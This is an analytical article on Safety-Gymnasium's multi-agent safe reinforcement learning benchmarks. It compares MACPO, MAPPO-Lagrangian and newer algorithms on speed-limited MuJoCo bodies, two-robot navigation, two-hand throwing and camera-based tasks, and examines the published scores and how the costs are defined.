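For a speed limit, the torso readings matter most, because they give each agent the body's speed. The original Multi-Agent MuJoCo left them out by mistake, and the Farama Foundation lists this among the corrections in its own copy. Without them, an agent would have to infer the body's speed from its own joints. Ji and colleagues cite the original version, but their descriptions of the Ant's partitions match the wording of the corrected copy almost exactly. Safety-Gymnasium therefore probably builds on the corrected copy, in which each agent can tell when the team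 is close to the limit.

In Gu and colleagues' algorithms, each agent's policy receives only its local observation, while the critics receive the full state. One shared critic estimates reward, and each agent has its own cost critic. The critics are used only during training, so the trained agents can act on local observations alone. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

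Ji and colleagues probably train their agents the same way, because both their cost-aware multi-agent algorithms come from that paper. Their table of training settings lists learning rates and batch sizes but not the critics' inputs.

Full-state critics help with credit assignment. A critic that receives the state of all four legs can learn that the back legs were already pushing hard when the Ant exceeded the speed limit, so its estimates are less noisy than those of a critic that receives only the front legs' state. Those estimates help train the front agent's policy, but the policy still acts without readings from the back legs.

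These tasks are nevertheless a weak test of partial observability. If each agent can see the torso's velocity, it has the most important information about the constraint. It may not see the angles and speeds of the other agents' joints, but in a steady gait these follow a regular pattern, and the agent can partly infer them from its own joints and the torso's motion. Much of the remaining difficulty would exist even if every agent saw everything, because the agents act at the same time and none of them knows which torques its teammates are about to choose.

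The published results do not separate the two difficulties either, because Ji and colleagues report only one set of scores for each partition. Comparing partitions of the same body does not help much. Each agent in the 6x1 HalfCheetah controls one joint, compared with three in the 2x3 version, and may also see less of the body, so a lower return could come from more agents to coordinate or from less information. A cleaner experiment would keep the partition fixed and vary only how much of the body each agent can see.

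### An earlier suite with similar names

Gu and colleagues published their own collection, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, two years before Safety-Gymnasium. It also builds on Multi-Agent MuJoCo and uses the same names for its partitions, but none of its tasks has a speed limit. "Ant 2x4" therefore refers to two different safety problems:

| Body | Cost of 1 in Gu and colleagues' suite | Their cost limit | Cost of 1 in Safety-Gymnasium | Its cost limit |
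|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Too close to a wall, or toppled over | 0.2 | Above the speed limit | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | Too close to a moving bomb | 5 | Above the speed limit | 25 |

In Gu and colleagues' version, the Ant runs along a 10-metre-wide corridor whose walls bend at 30 degrees. It incurs a cost whenever it is less than 1.8 metres from a wall, or when its torso is lower than 0.2 metres or higher than 1.0 metres, which counts as toppling. The HalfCheetah also runs in a corridor. Its walls carry no cost, but the robot has to stay at least 9 metres from bombs that move along the corridor with it. The suite also contains two bodies that are not among the six in Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, ManyAgent Ant and a pair of coupled HalfCheetahs.

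The cost limits also differ. If Gu and colleagues' limit of 0.2 applies to the plain total over an episode, as Safety-Gymnasium's scores do, it allows the Ant one unsafe step in every five episodes. Safety-Gymnasium allows 125 times as many. Gu and colleagues kept the original reward, but returns are still not comparable because the tasks differ. Their Ant may run as fast as it can but has to follow the bends in the corridor, while Safety-Gymnasium's Ant has open ground but has to limit its speed.

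The earlier suite already has this mismatch between formula and simulator. Its costs for walls, toppling and bombs depend on where the torso is after the step, which depends on every agent's action. Gu and colleagues justified individual costs with an example about separate cars, but their MuJoCo costs, like Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits, apply to a shared body's motion.

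## How well do teams of agents keep to the speed limit?

In the 2023 launch results, teams trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight partitions, and teams trained with MACPO did so on four. All of the teams earned less reward than a single controller trained with PPO-Lag on the same body, and some earned less than a robot would by standing still.

Gu and colleagues designed MACPO as the team version of CPO, and MAPPO-Lagrangian as the team version of PPO-Lag.

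### How the agents take turns

Both algorithms follow the same cycle. The team runs its current policies for a batch of steps, 10,000 in Ji and colleagues' settings, and the critics estimate how much each action raised or lowered later reward and cost. The algorithm then updates the agents one at a time in random order. The first agent's update treats its teammates' policies as unchanged. For each later agent, the reward estimate accounts for the new policies of the agents updated before it. Once every agent has been updated, the team collects a new batch.

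Having agents take turns updating keeps them from combining changes that would each help alone but do harm together. Suppose an Ant gains 3 points if either its front legs or its back legs push harder, but tips over and loses 4 if both do. If the front and back agents updated at the same moment, each would switch to the harder push to gain 3, and the team would lose 4. If the front agent updates first, it adopts the harder push. A harder push by the back agent would then turn the gain of 3 into a loss of 4, so the back agent keeps its old action.

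The method rests on an identity from earlier work on teams without constraints. For two agents it is

A(s, a¹, a²) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²).

The left side is the advantage of the joint action. The right side adds the advantage of agent 1's action, given what its teammate usually does, to the further advantage of agent 2's action once agent 1's action is known. In the example, 3 + (−7) = −4. The identity holds for any number of agents, without any assumption about how their contributions combine. If every term in the sum is positive, the joint advantage is positive too.

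*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes MACPO as essentially treating the whole team as one big agent. This description fits the shared reward, but each agent still has its own policy, update and cost limit.

### What MACPO guarantees

In its theoretical form, MACPO guarantees that no update lowers the team's expected return and that every policy along the way keeps each agent's expected cost within its limit. The proof uses an upper bound on agent i's cost after a round of updates:

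new cost ≤ old cost + Lⁱ + ν · (D¹ + … + Dⁿ).

Lⁱ is how much agent i's new policy would change the cost if its teammates kept their old ones. Each D measures how far one agent's policy has moved, using the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between its old and new policies at the state where they differ most. The factor ν converts these policy changes into the largest change in cost they could cause. Each agent may choose only policies that keep this bound within its limit, after allowing for the policy changes that earlier agents have already made.

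The guarantee is too cautious to train with. Gu and colleagues define ν as 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage, where γ is the discount factor. Ji and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes the fraction 39,600. If the largest cost advantage is only 1, meaning that no single action changes the expected later cost by more than one violation, then ν is also 39,600. Ji and colleagues let each agent's policy move by a KL divergence of 0.01 per update, so for two agents the last term of the bound would be 39,600 × 0.02 = 792. The discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. To keep the term below 10, the agents' combined KL divergence would have to be about 80 times smaller than the settings allow.

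The practical version of MACPO leaves this term out, and the theorem no longer covers it. Other approximations weaken the guarantee further:

- The KL limit applies to the average over the states in the batch, so a policy can change a great deal in a state that the team seldom visits.
- MACPO relies on the same linear estimates as CPO, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting step can produce a policy that exceeds the limit.
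- The theorem assumes exact advantages for every state and action, whereas the critics estimate them from a finite batch.

MACPO limits the damage by trying the full step first and shortening it if necessary. If the policy still exceeds the limit, the agent takes a step that lowers the cost, as in CPO. This corrects the violation only after it has happened.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, also criticise existing methods for generally assuming that training starts from a safe policy, and MACPO for having no proof that it converges. The assumption is probably harmless for a speed limit, because an untrained body hardly moves forwards. The lack of a convergence proof matters more, because a team whose return is guaranteed never to fall could still stop improving while it is moving very slowly.

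### MAPPO-Lagrangian's price on speeding

MAPPO-Lagrangian has no hard limit on each step. Every agent charges itself for cost at its own price λ. Apart from a term that is the same for every action, the agent replaces its reward advantage A with

A − λ · A_C,

where A_C is the advantage of its action in terms of cost. It then makes a clipped update of the kind PPO uses, with five passes over the batch. Gu and colleagues call this a "soft" form of safety, and note that five passes may be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training. On their own tasks, cost soon settled within the limit anyway.

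This scheme could make a team move more slowly than the speed limit requires. The agents share one cost signal, so after a batch of violations they all increase their penalty weights and slow down together.

The penalty weight λ can also rise much faster than it falls. A team that speeds on all 1,000 steps exceeds the cost limit of 25 by 975, while a team that never speeds is only 25 under it. For teams, Ji and colleagues adjusted λ by plain gradient descent, which changes it in proportion to this gap, so undoing one batch of constant speeding could take about 39 batches without a violation. For PPO-Lag, which has a single controller, they used a learning rate of 0.035 instead of 0.78 and the Adam optimiser, which evens out the size of successive changes.

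### Scores on the eight partitions

The table gives the results Ji and colleagues published when Safety-Gymnasium launched, with return before the slash and cost after it. MAPPO and HAPPO ignore cost. Despite its name, MAPPO-Lagrangian is closer to HAPPO than to MAPPO, because it and HAPPO both update their agents in sequence.

| Partition | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
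| Ant 2x4 | 4,260 / 894 | 5,369 / 978 | 2,423 / 0.00 | 2,169 / 3.39 |
| Ant 4x2 | 4,309 / 950 | 4,613 / 859 | 2,171 / 0.00 | 2,172 / 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 5,058 / 976 | 5,606 / 943 | 1,751 / 0.33 | 2,470 / 32.06 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 5,062 / 981 | 5,541 / 944 | 1,439 / 0.61 | 1,831 / 9.33 |
| Hopper 3x1 | 2,115 / 565 | 2,208 / 551 | 1,002 / 0.00 | 461 / 25.78 |
| Humanoid, two agents | 975 / 159 | 2,718 / 430 | 527 / 21.00 | 512 / 32.50 |
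| Swimmer 2x1 | 40 / 102 | 52 / 267 | 28 / 59.73 | −4 / 20.83 |
| Walker2d 2x3 | 2,691 / 575 | 4,183 / 842 | 1,619 / 0.33 | 714 / 30.22 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian kept its cost below 1 on six partitions. Its cost was close to the limit but within it on Humanoid, and more than twice the limit on Swimmer. MACPO exceeded the limit on four partitions, by 21% to 30% on three of them and by 0.78 on Hopper, which could easily be chance. Five of these 16 scores therefore contradict Ji and colleagues' statement that every cost-aware algorithm stays within the limit on the velocity tasks. They do not report how many random seeds they averaged over.

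MACPO did much better in Gu and colleagues' own tests. With five seeds, both algorithms reduced cost to about zero and kept it there, and MACPO's cost fell more steadily. Those tests used walls and other obstacles, which leave room for error. In the Ant's corridor, for example, a strip 6.4 metres wide is free of cost, and the Ant can stay in the middle of it without giving up any reward. Under a speed limit, reward keeps increasing with speed up to the point where cost begins. The best policy therefore travels at the limit, where a small error in MACPO's cost estimate is enough to make the team exceed it.

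### What a cost near zero gives up

Under the benchmark's rules, a cost of 0.33 is no better than a cost of 24, because both are under the limit of 25. A team with a cost of 0.33 could have used the rest of the limit to gain more reward.

Using the allowance to exceed the speed limit would have gained the teams little. A single controller of the HalfCheetah would gain roughly 95 points by running 25 steps at PPO's full speed instead of at the speed limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian's teams lost far more than that because they also ran slowly on all the other steps.

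We can estimate how slowly the HalfCheetah team ran from its reward formula. The penalty for motor effort is at most 0.6 per step, so a return of 1,751 means an average speed between 1.75 and 2.35 metres per second. If the single-agent limit of 3.21 applied, the team ran at 55% to 73% of the permitted speed.

MACPO's score on the same partition gives an estimate of MAPPO-Lagrangian's lost return that does not depend on the exact speed limit. MACPO's team had a return of 2,470 but exceeded the cost limit by about seven violations. Those seven steps can hardly have added more than 30 points, so a team policy with a return near 2,440 and a cost within the limit almost certainly exists. MAPPO-Lagrangian's return was about 690 points, or 28%, below that level.

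MAPPO-Lagrangian's Hopper team had a return of 1,002 and a cost of exactly zero. A Hopper earns 1 point per step for staying upright, so one that stands still for a full episode earns 1,000. The simplest explanation is that the three agents learned to stand still, although runs in which the Hopper moved well and then fell could average out to the same return. MACPO's team earned less than half as much, which means it usually fell before the episode was half over.

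On Swimmer, MACPO stayed within the cost limit only because its team failed to swim. Its return of −4 means the team either drifted slightly backwards or was penalized more for motor effort than it was rewarded for moving forward. It still exceeded the speed limit on about 21 steps per episode, presumably in brief jerks.

### One controller against several

The next table shows the return of a single controller on each body, without and with the constraint, and the share of that return that the corresponding team reached.

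| Partition | PPO | MAPPO's share | PPO-Lag | MAPPO-Lagrangian's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 5,900 | 72% | 3,222 | 75% |
| Ant 4x2 | 5,900 | 73% | 3,222 | 67% |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 7,014 | 72% | 3,025 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 7,014 | 72% | 3,025 | 48% |
| Hopper 3x1 | 2,378 | 89% | 1,348 | 74% |
| Humanoid, two agents | 9,118 | 11% | 6,587 | 8% |
| Swimmer 2x1 | 121 | 33% | 68 | 41% |
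| Walker2d 2x3 | 6,312 | 43% | 2,757 | 59% |

On Humanoid, neither MAPPO nor MAPPO-Lagrangian learned to keep the body upright. MAPPO has no constraint to obey, yet its return was only 975, against 9,118 for PPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 527, against 6,587 for PPO-Lag. A Humanoid collects 5 points for every step it stays upright and loses at most about 0.3 for motor effort, so unless it moved backwards, it stayed up for about 200 steps on average with MAPPO and about 110 with MAPPO-Lagrangian. HAPPO did better but still reached only 30% of PPO's return.

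The Humanoid team's cost of 21.00 is below the limit of 25 only because these falls end its episodes early. The limit assumes an episode of 1,000 steps. If the Humanoid falls after 110 steps, a cost of 21 means it was speeding on about a fifth of them. At that rate, a full episode would have a cost of about 190.

In HalfCheetah, the constraint does seem to cause a loss. MAPPO's teams kept 72% of PPO's return whether two or six agents shared the body. With the constraint, the share was 58% for two agents and 48% for six. A speed limit should help the team here, because it lowers the return that the team has to match. If the limit was the same for the team and the single agent, even MAPPO's slower gait was easily fast enough to reach it.

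The bonus for staying upright inflates the Ant figures. If both the team's Ant and the single controller's Ant stayed up for whole episodes, 1,000 points of each return came from this bonus. Subtracting those points lowers MAPPO-Lagrangian's return from 75% to 64% of the single controller's with two agents, and from 67% to 53% with four.

MAPPO-Lagrangian's returns fell with more agents on both bodies that have two partitions, by 10% on Ant and 18% on HalfCheetah. This could happen if every agent slows down in response to the same violation. The Ant result is weak support for that explanation because HAPPO, which has no constraint, also lost 14% there. On HalfCheetah, HAPPO lost only 1%, so the constraint is a more likely cause of MAPPO-Lagrangian's drop there.

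### Other reasons for the gap

Besides team control, the two sets of runs differ in their training settings. Ji and colleagues gave the team algorithms larger networks, with hidden layers of 128 units instead of 64, but half as much data per batch. PPO-Lag made up to 40 passes over each batch of 20,000 steps, while MAPPO-Lagrangian made five passes over each batch of 10,000. The learning rates for the policies and for λ also differed. Nobody can tell from the scores how much of the gap would remain if a single controller used the teams' settings.

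A Humanoid that still falls after 110 steps seems to be at an early stage of learning, and longer training might have helped it more than a better algorithm. The comparison is fair only if both sets of runs had the same number of training steps.

The speed limits may also have differed, since the developers set the limits for teams in separate experiments. MAPPO's HalfCheetah with two agents averaged between 5.1 and 5.7 metres per second. If the developers used the same rule as for single controllers and set the limit at half of MAPPO's speed, it would have been about 2.5 to 2.8 instead of 3.2. MAPPO-Lagrangian's return of 1,751 would then be 62% to 69% of what the limit allows, up from 55%. A lower limit would therefore explain less than half of the gap on HalfCheetah. No plausible speed limit explains the result on Humanoid, because standing still would have earned 5,000.

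### Newer algorithms

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are still common baselines. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) tests both in a navigation task with no speed limit, where agents have to reach a goal and stay connected for the whole episode. It reports the share of episodes that satisfied the constraint, a stricter measure than average cost. Over six seeds, with 128 starting positions each, MAPPO-Lagrangian was again the safer of the two, satisfying the constraint in 57% of episodes compared with 31% for MACPO. Unconstrained MAPPO did so in less than 1%. MAPPO-Lagrangian both reached the goal and satisfied the constraint in only 33% of episodes.

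Some later work reduces how much information agents must share. The 2025 survey describes Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, which does not require a strictly central learner, as promising in environments with many agents. Central training takes little compute for two to six agents on one simulated body, so the velocity tasks hardly need this method.

Li and Azizan address a weakness of MACPO, whose agents estimate cost from their teammates' old policies. Their algorithm, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), requires the constraint to hold at every step rather than on average. They write the constraint as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state. For a speed limit, h(x) could be the limit minus the current speed.

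A state can satisfy such a rule even when a later violation is unavoidable. For example, an Ant just below the speed limit may have so much momentum in its legs that it will exceed the limit whatever the agents do next. MADAC therefore learns a safety value for each state, which is the smallest future value of h, with later steps discounted. If the safety value is zero or more, the team can stay safe indefinitely. Li and Azizan call the set of such states a controlled invariant set.

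Each agent learns a safety policy, trained only to raise the safety value, and a task policy, trained to earn reward. Inside the safe set, the task policy may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the body safe. Outside the set, it copies the safety policy. The agents update one at a time, as in MACPO, but each agent checks safety against its teammates' latest policies. An agent that updates later can therefore detect when an earlier agent's update has already used up the margin below the limit.

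The Ant in the earlier example exceeds its limit of 2.6 metres per second only if both agents push. When both are easing off, the agent that updates first can push without breaking the limit, so it does. Its teammate then keeps easing off, because pushing as well would break the limit. The team settles at 2.6 metres per second and doesn't swing between too fast and too slow.

Li and Azizan prove that the exact version of their method always reaches such a resting point, a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy without breaking the shared constraint. This equilibrium need not be the best one. If pushing with the front legs alone gave 2.5 instead of 2.6, the team could settle there and never reach 2.6, because both agents would have to change at once. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions. MADAC itself uses neural networks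 and Lagrange multipliers, so its guarantee is approximate in practice, like MACPO's.

Li and Azizan tested MADAC on multi-agent versions of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. On HalfCheetah, it achieved significantly higher return than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and kept to the constraints at least as well. The unconstrained algorithms HAPPO and HASAC achieved even higher returns but violated the constraints heavily. MADAC aims to keep cost near zero rather than use up an allowance, so its higher return is evidence that a team can be as safe as MAPPO-Lagrangian's without being as slow.

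Some of MADAC's advantage may have little to do with safety. It builds on HASAC, which stores old experience and keeps learning from it, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian discard each batch after use. The HalfCheetah baselines are also all team algorithms, so the results show progress among teams but not how MADAC compares with a single controller. That comparison would require running MADAC and a single-controller method built on the same kind of learner, with the same speed limit and number of training steps.

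## What do the tasks with several separate robots or hands add?

When each agent has its own body, one agent can break a safety rule while its partner keeps to it. That cannot happen in the multi-agent velocity tasks, because an Ant has only one speed and all its agents share the resulting cost. Two robots on the same floor can have different costs, and one can raise the other's cost by blocking or pushing it. Safety-Gymnasium has three groups of tasks like this. In MultiGoal, two robots drive to different goals on the same floor. In the Shadow Hand tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch an object. In FreightFranka, a mobile base and an arm are separate agents. Researchers have published very few scores for any of these tasks.

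### The rules of MultiGoal

The floor has a red goal and a blue goal, and each robot earns reward only from the goal of its own colour. Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* gives the reward at each step as

r = (D_last − D_now) · β,

where D_last and D_now are the robot's distances from its goal before and after the step, and β is a constant that scales the reward. Moving away from the goal makes the reward negative. As in the single-robot Goal task, reaching it earns a bonus, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

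The task has three levels. At the start of an episode, the simulator scatters the robots and objects at random over a square, which grows with the level:

| Level | Square | Hazards | Vases | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 2 m | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 3 × 3 m | 8 | 1 | Entering a hazard |
| 2 | 4 × 4 m | 10 | 10 | Entering a hazard, touching a vase or setting it moving |

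The single vase at level 1 is only an obstacle, and there is no penalty for hitting it. Level 2 has more hazards, but they are less dense, at 0.63 per square metre compared with 0.89 at level 1. The robots also have 78% more floor space, so they should meet less often. Any extra difficulty at level 2 must therefore come mainly from the vases and the longer distances.

### Does a collision cost anything?

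The documentation is inconsistent about collisions between robots. Its descriptions of levels 1 and 2 say the robots should avoid colliding with each other, but its cost tables for both levels list only hazards and vases. If the tables are complete, a collision adds no cost unless it sends a robot into a hazard or, at level 2, a vase. Anyone with the software can check this by driving the two robots into each other on an empty patch of floor and reading the cost.

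The sensor lists have the same gap. Each robot has 16 lidar readings for the red goal and 16 for the blue one and, from level 1, 16 each for hazards and vases. It has none for the other robot, so it can detect its partner's goal but not its partner's position. The lidar has a range of 3 metres, which covers the whole square at level 0, where the diagonal is 2.8 metres, but not at level 2, where it is 5.7 metres.

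A robot can still get some indirect clues about its partner's position. If a goal moves once a robot reaches it, as in the single-robot Goal task, a robot can tell where its partner was when it detects a sudden jump in the partner's goal. Using this clue later requires memory, which the networks that Ji and colleagues gave their team algorithms lack. During training, a central critic could work out the robots' relative position if it receives both robots' readings, because both robots measure their distance and direction from the same two goals.

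### When two routes cross

Suppose the red robot starts 1 metre west of a crossing point and its goal is 1 metre east of it. The blue robot starts 1 metre south of the same point and its goal is 1 metre north. Both robots are 20 centimetres wide and move 2 centimetres per step. (The sizes and speeds are invented.) If both drive straight ahead, they touch after 43 steps. If one of them first waits for 15 steps, they miss each other by about a centimetre:

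| Red | Blue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | They collide |
| Waits | Goes | Red arrives after 115 steps, blue after 100 |
| Goes | Waits | Red arrives after 100 steps, blue after 115 |
| Waits | Waits | They collide 15 steps later |

A robot gives up little by waiting. The distance rewards for a trip add up to β times the total distance gained, which is 2 metres however long the trip takes, and the robot that waits loses only 15 of its 1,000 steps. It is harder to decide which robot should wait, and when. Neither robot senses the other, so the red one cannot tell this situation from one in which the blue robot is far away. A fixed rule such as "red always gives way" doesn't help, because the red robot cannot detect when to apply it.

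Suppose there is a hazard just north of the crossing point. The blue robot drives into the side of the red one and pushes it into the hazard, and the red robot takes 12 steps to get out. Under the cost tables, the red robot's cost is 12 and the blue robot's is zero, although either could have prevented the collision by waiting.

The constrained Markov game fits this case better than it fits the Ant. Whether a robot is inside a hazard depends on its own position, so it makes sense to give each robot its own cost. The blue robot's action affects the red robot's cost by changing the state, like the car that runs a red light in Gu and colleagues' example.

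The usual scoring discards this advantage. SafePO conventionally averages cost over the agents at each step and then adds up the averages (Patel and Truong, 2026, *Co2PO*). If the red robot has a cost of 50 and the blue robot has none, the team's score is 25, exactly at the limit. With a separate limit of 25 for each robot, the red one would be at double its limit. Averaging changes nothing in the velocity tasks, because every agent presumably has the same cost.

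An older experiment in a different simulation suggests that penalizing collisions would not be enough to prevent them. *MAMPS* (2019) tested MADDPG, a team algorithm with no hard constraint, on agents that had to reach goals among obstacles and were penalized for each collision. With four agents and four obstacles, fewer than half of the agents got through an episode without a violation. Safety fell further as the number of agents or obstacles rose. Adding a shield, which replaces an agent's action when it could lead to an unavoidable violation, kept every agent safe in all 500 test episodes.

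### Scores on MultiGoal

Ji and colleagues' multi-agent results cover only the velocity tasks. Patel and Truong's preprint includes MultiGoal scores and a new algorithm, Co2PO, that addresses the missing information about the partner. Each agent has a small network that predicts whether the agent will incur a cost within the next few steps. When the predicted risk is above a threshold, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's position, a learned code for what the agent is about to do, and a signal for whether it will give way. The other agents read the most relevant messages before they act. The rest of the training resembles MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

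In the crossing example, the blue robot would send a message to warn the red one that it is coming. But the risk network learns from the costs that the simulator assigns. If collisions between robots have no cost, the network can learn to predict a hazard ahead but isn't trained to flag a partner on a collision course over open floor. Both robots might then send no warning before they collide.

Patel and Truong report feasible return, which is the highest return at any checkpoint in training where the average cost was within the limit. They averaged it over their MultiGoal settings, using three random seeds:

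| Algorithm | Takes cost into account | Feasible return |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | No | 13.00 |
| Co2PO | Yes | 10.00 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 7.09 |
| MAPPO | No | 3.38 |
| MACPO | Yes | 0.69 |

Co2PO leads MAPPO-Lagrangian by 2.91 points, or 41%, compared with about 7% on the velocity tasks. Patel and Truong caution that small baseline values inflate the percentage. For scale, TRPO-Lag's return with a single Point robot on level 1 of the Goal task was about 19, though the comparison is rough because of averaging over several settings.

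These scores are weak evidence because the preprint's statements about them conflict. Patel and Truong state that no method reached the cost limit in any MultiGoal setting, which would mean that none of the five algorithms has a feasible return. Elsewhere they refer to one MultiGoal environment in which the limit was reachable, and the scores could come from that one. They also claim that Co2PO has a higher feasible return than the leading baselines in all settings, but HAPPO's is 30% higher here.

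HAPPO's lead is weak evidence about its safety. HAPPO doesn't use cost in training, so any checkpoint within the cost limit met it by chance, perhaps early in training while the robots still moved slowly, or in an unusually low-cost set of test episodes. Taking the best of many checkpoints makes such chance results more likely to be reported. Each algorithm's final cost would be more informative, but the summary table gives it only for the velocity tasks.

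The comparison also does not show that the gain comes from predicting risk, because Co2PO's agents can exchange messages while they act and the other four algorithms' agents cannot. In a task where the robots have no sensor for each other, any channel that reports the partner's position might produce a similar gain.

### Two hands and one object

The Shadow Hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, which can simulate many copies of a task at once. Each hand is a model of the Shadow Hand, a robotic hand with 24 joints, 20 of which have their own motors. The right hand has to catch an object that falls near it and throw it to the left hand, which has to catch it and bring it to a target position.

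Ji and colleagues describe two versions. In Hand Over, both palms face upwards and the bases of the hands are fixed, so a controller for both hands chooses 40 numbers per step. In Hand Over Catch, an upright hand throws to one with its palm up, and each hand can also shift and turn its base, which raises the total to 52. The reward at each step is

r = exp(−0.2 · (α · d + φ)),

where d is the object's distance from the target, φ is the angle between its orientation and the target's, and α sets the relative weight of distance. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the object is at the target and correctly turned.

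The safety rules concern the joints of one forefinger. Joint 4 swings the finger sideways, while joints 2 and 3 bend it in the middle and at the base. Writing θ for a joint's angle, the two rules are:

- **Safety Joint:** cost = 1 if θ₄ is outside [−10°, 10°], otherwise 0.
- **Safety Finger:** cost = 1 if θ₂ or θ₃ is outside [22.5°, 67.5°], or θ₄ is outside [−10°, 10°], otherwise 0.

Each rule allows only the middle half of a joint's full range. Joint 4 can move from −20° to 20°, and Ji and colleagues give joints 2 and 3 a range of 0° to 90°. Safety Finger is much stricter than the other rule, because a finger with all three angles set at random would meet it only one time in eight. It also rules out a straight finger, so the hand has to throw or catch with its forefinger half bent. The cost is 1 whether one joint is outside its allowed range or all three are.

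Safety-Gymnasium justifies these limits by the risk to real hardware. A policy that works well in simulation may still damage a physical hand by driving its joints too hard.

Ji and colleagues do not say which hand's forefinger the rules apply to. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, the project page for a separate suite by Gu and colleagues, describes a similar throwing task in which the limit applies to a finger of the hand that starts with the object. If Safety-Gymnasium follows the same rule, only the throwing hand can incur a cost. SafePO's averaging would then halve that cost, so a thrower that broke the rule on 50 steps would score 25 and pass.

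The catching hand can still affect the thrower's cost. In Hand Over Catch, the catcher can move its base to meet a short or crooked throw, so the thrower can keep its forefinger within the limits even if that makes its aim worse. In Hand Over, the catcher's base is fixed, so the throw has to be more accurate.

The hands probably have better information about each other than the MultiGoal robots do. Ji and colleagues list 398 readings for Hand Over, including the joints of both hands and the object's position and speed. Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym Benchmark* shows that each hand in Gu and colleagues' suite receives only 211 of these, which cover its own joints, the object and the target, but not the other hand. Even then, the catcher can follow the object through the air without knowing how the thrower's fingers moved.

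### A base and an arm as different agents

In MultiGoal and the hand tasks, the two agents have the same kind of body, but FreightFranka pairs a mobile base with a robotic arm, a combination that Safety-Gymnasium's developers took from automated warehouses. The two agents have different motors and jobs, so they cannot simply use copies of one policy. Driving the base also moves the arm, so the agents are less independent than two robots on a floor. If the base stops abruptly, it could swing the arm into an obstacle, and the arm's agent might have no time to prevent it. Ji and colleagues' launch paper gives cost formulas for the hands but none for FreightFranka.

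### Scores on the hand and FreightFranka tasks

Ji and colleagues published no scores for either group. The closest later result is in *MOSDT* (Xia and Xu, 2025), which studies offline learning, where an algorithm trains on recorded episodes without running the simulator. Its benchmark has 18 multi-agent tasks from three sources, which it lists as MuJoCo, Safety Gym and Isaac Gym. These probably correspond to the velocity tasks, MultiGoal, and the hand or FreightFranka tasks. The paper's algorithm, also called MOSDT, had the best return on 14 tasks and stayed within the cost limit on all 18.

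MOSDT gives each agent a copy of the same small network, which acts on that agent's own observations. It trains this network together with a teacher network that combines information from all the agents. The small network learns to imitate both the recorded actions and the teacher's, and it also receives a signal for whether the episode's total cost counts as safe. According to the *MOSDT* poster, removing the teacher made policies unsafe or lowered their returns in 12 tasks. Sharing the small network raised returns by up to 38 times, mostly in tasks with three or more agents.

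An offline algorithm can hardly learn to stay within a limit unless some of the recorded episodes stay within it. Xia and Xu's result therefore suggests that earlier policies performed these tasks safely at least sometimes. But 14 wins in 18 tasks does not show how much staying safe reduced the reward on any one task. Learning from good recordings is also easier than discovering safe behaviour by trial and error.

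No one has measured how hard the hand and FreightFranka tasks are for agents that learn by trial and error, so they could be easy or hard. MAPPO-Lagrangian might solve Safety Joint on its first run, since the rule restricts one sideways movement of one finger, or it might never learn to throw.

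## What changes when the agent sees only camera images?

An agent with a camera in place of sensor readings is under the same safety rules but no longer observes everything that determines the cost. Reversing into a hazard adds to the cost even if the hazard never appeared in the camera images. The two robots in MultiGoal have a limited version of this problem, since neither can sense the other. A robot with only a camera can also lose track of its goal, the hazards and its own speed.

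### Two uses of the word "vision"

Adding "Vision" to a task's name changes the agent's input to camera images. For example, SafetyPointCircle0-v0 returns 28 numbers, 12 from the Point robot's motion and direction sensors and 16 from lidar. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* loads the camera version as SafetyPointCircle0Vision-v0.

"Safe Vision" is a family of tasks with more detailed scenery, such as construction sites and racetracks. These tasks return sensor readings unless the task name includes the suffix. For example, Race belongs to this family, but an agent trained on SafetyPointRace1-v0 receives no camera images. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* states that all the tasks in this family and all the ordinary navigation tasks support both kinds of input, but it does not state this for the speed-limit or multi-agent tasks.

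Ji and colleagues offer colour images (RGB) or colour images with depth (RGB-D). The renderer returns three numbers per pixel for a colour image (red, green and blue) and one for a depth image. Neither their paper nor the task pages give the image size or the camera's position, so two papers could use the same task name but give the agent quite different images. The examples below assume a forward-facing camera fixed to the robot.

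### The Safe Vision tasks

The vision-based family has seven tasks. BuildingButton, BuildingGoal and BuildingPush move the Button, Goal and Push tasks to a construction site. In Race the robot drives along a short track, and in FormulaOne it drives round a large circuit. FadingEasy and FadingHard are navigation tasks in which objects gradually become invisible.

Each task has three levels. Level 0 has no safety rule except in FormulaOne, where touching a wall adds to the cost at every level. The table shows what the other levels add:

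| Task | Aim | What adds to the cost at level 1 | What changes at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildingButton | Touch whichever of four machines is the current target | Touching the wrong machine, hitting any of 4 moving robots, entering any of 4 risk areas | 6 robots and 8 risk areas |
| BuildingGoal | Dock at marked positions | Entering hazardous areas | The robot must also avoid exhaust fans |
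| BuildingPush | Push a box to marked positions | Entering either of 2 risk areas | 4 risk areas, and touching any of 4 oil drums adds to the cost |
| Race | Reach the goal | Entering any of 7 hazards, touching a wall | The robot starts further away |
| FormulaOne | Reach the next checkpoint | Touching a wall or any of 200 barriers | More of the barriers stand near the checkpoints |
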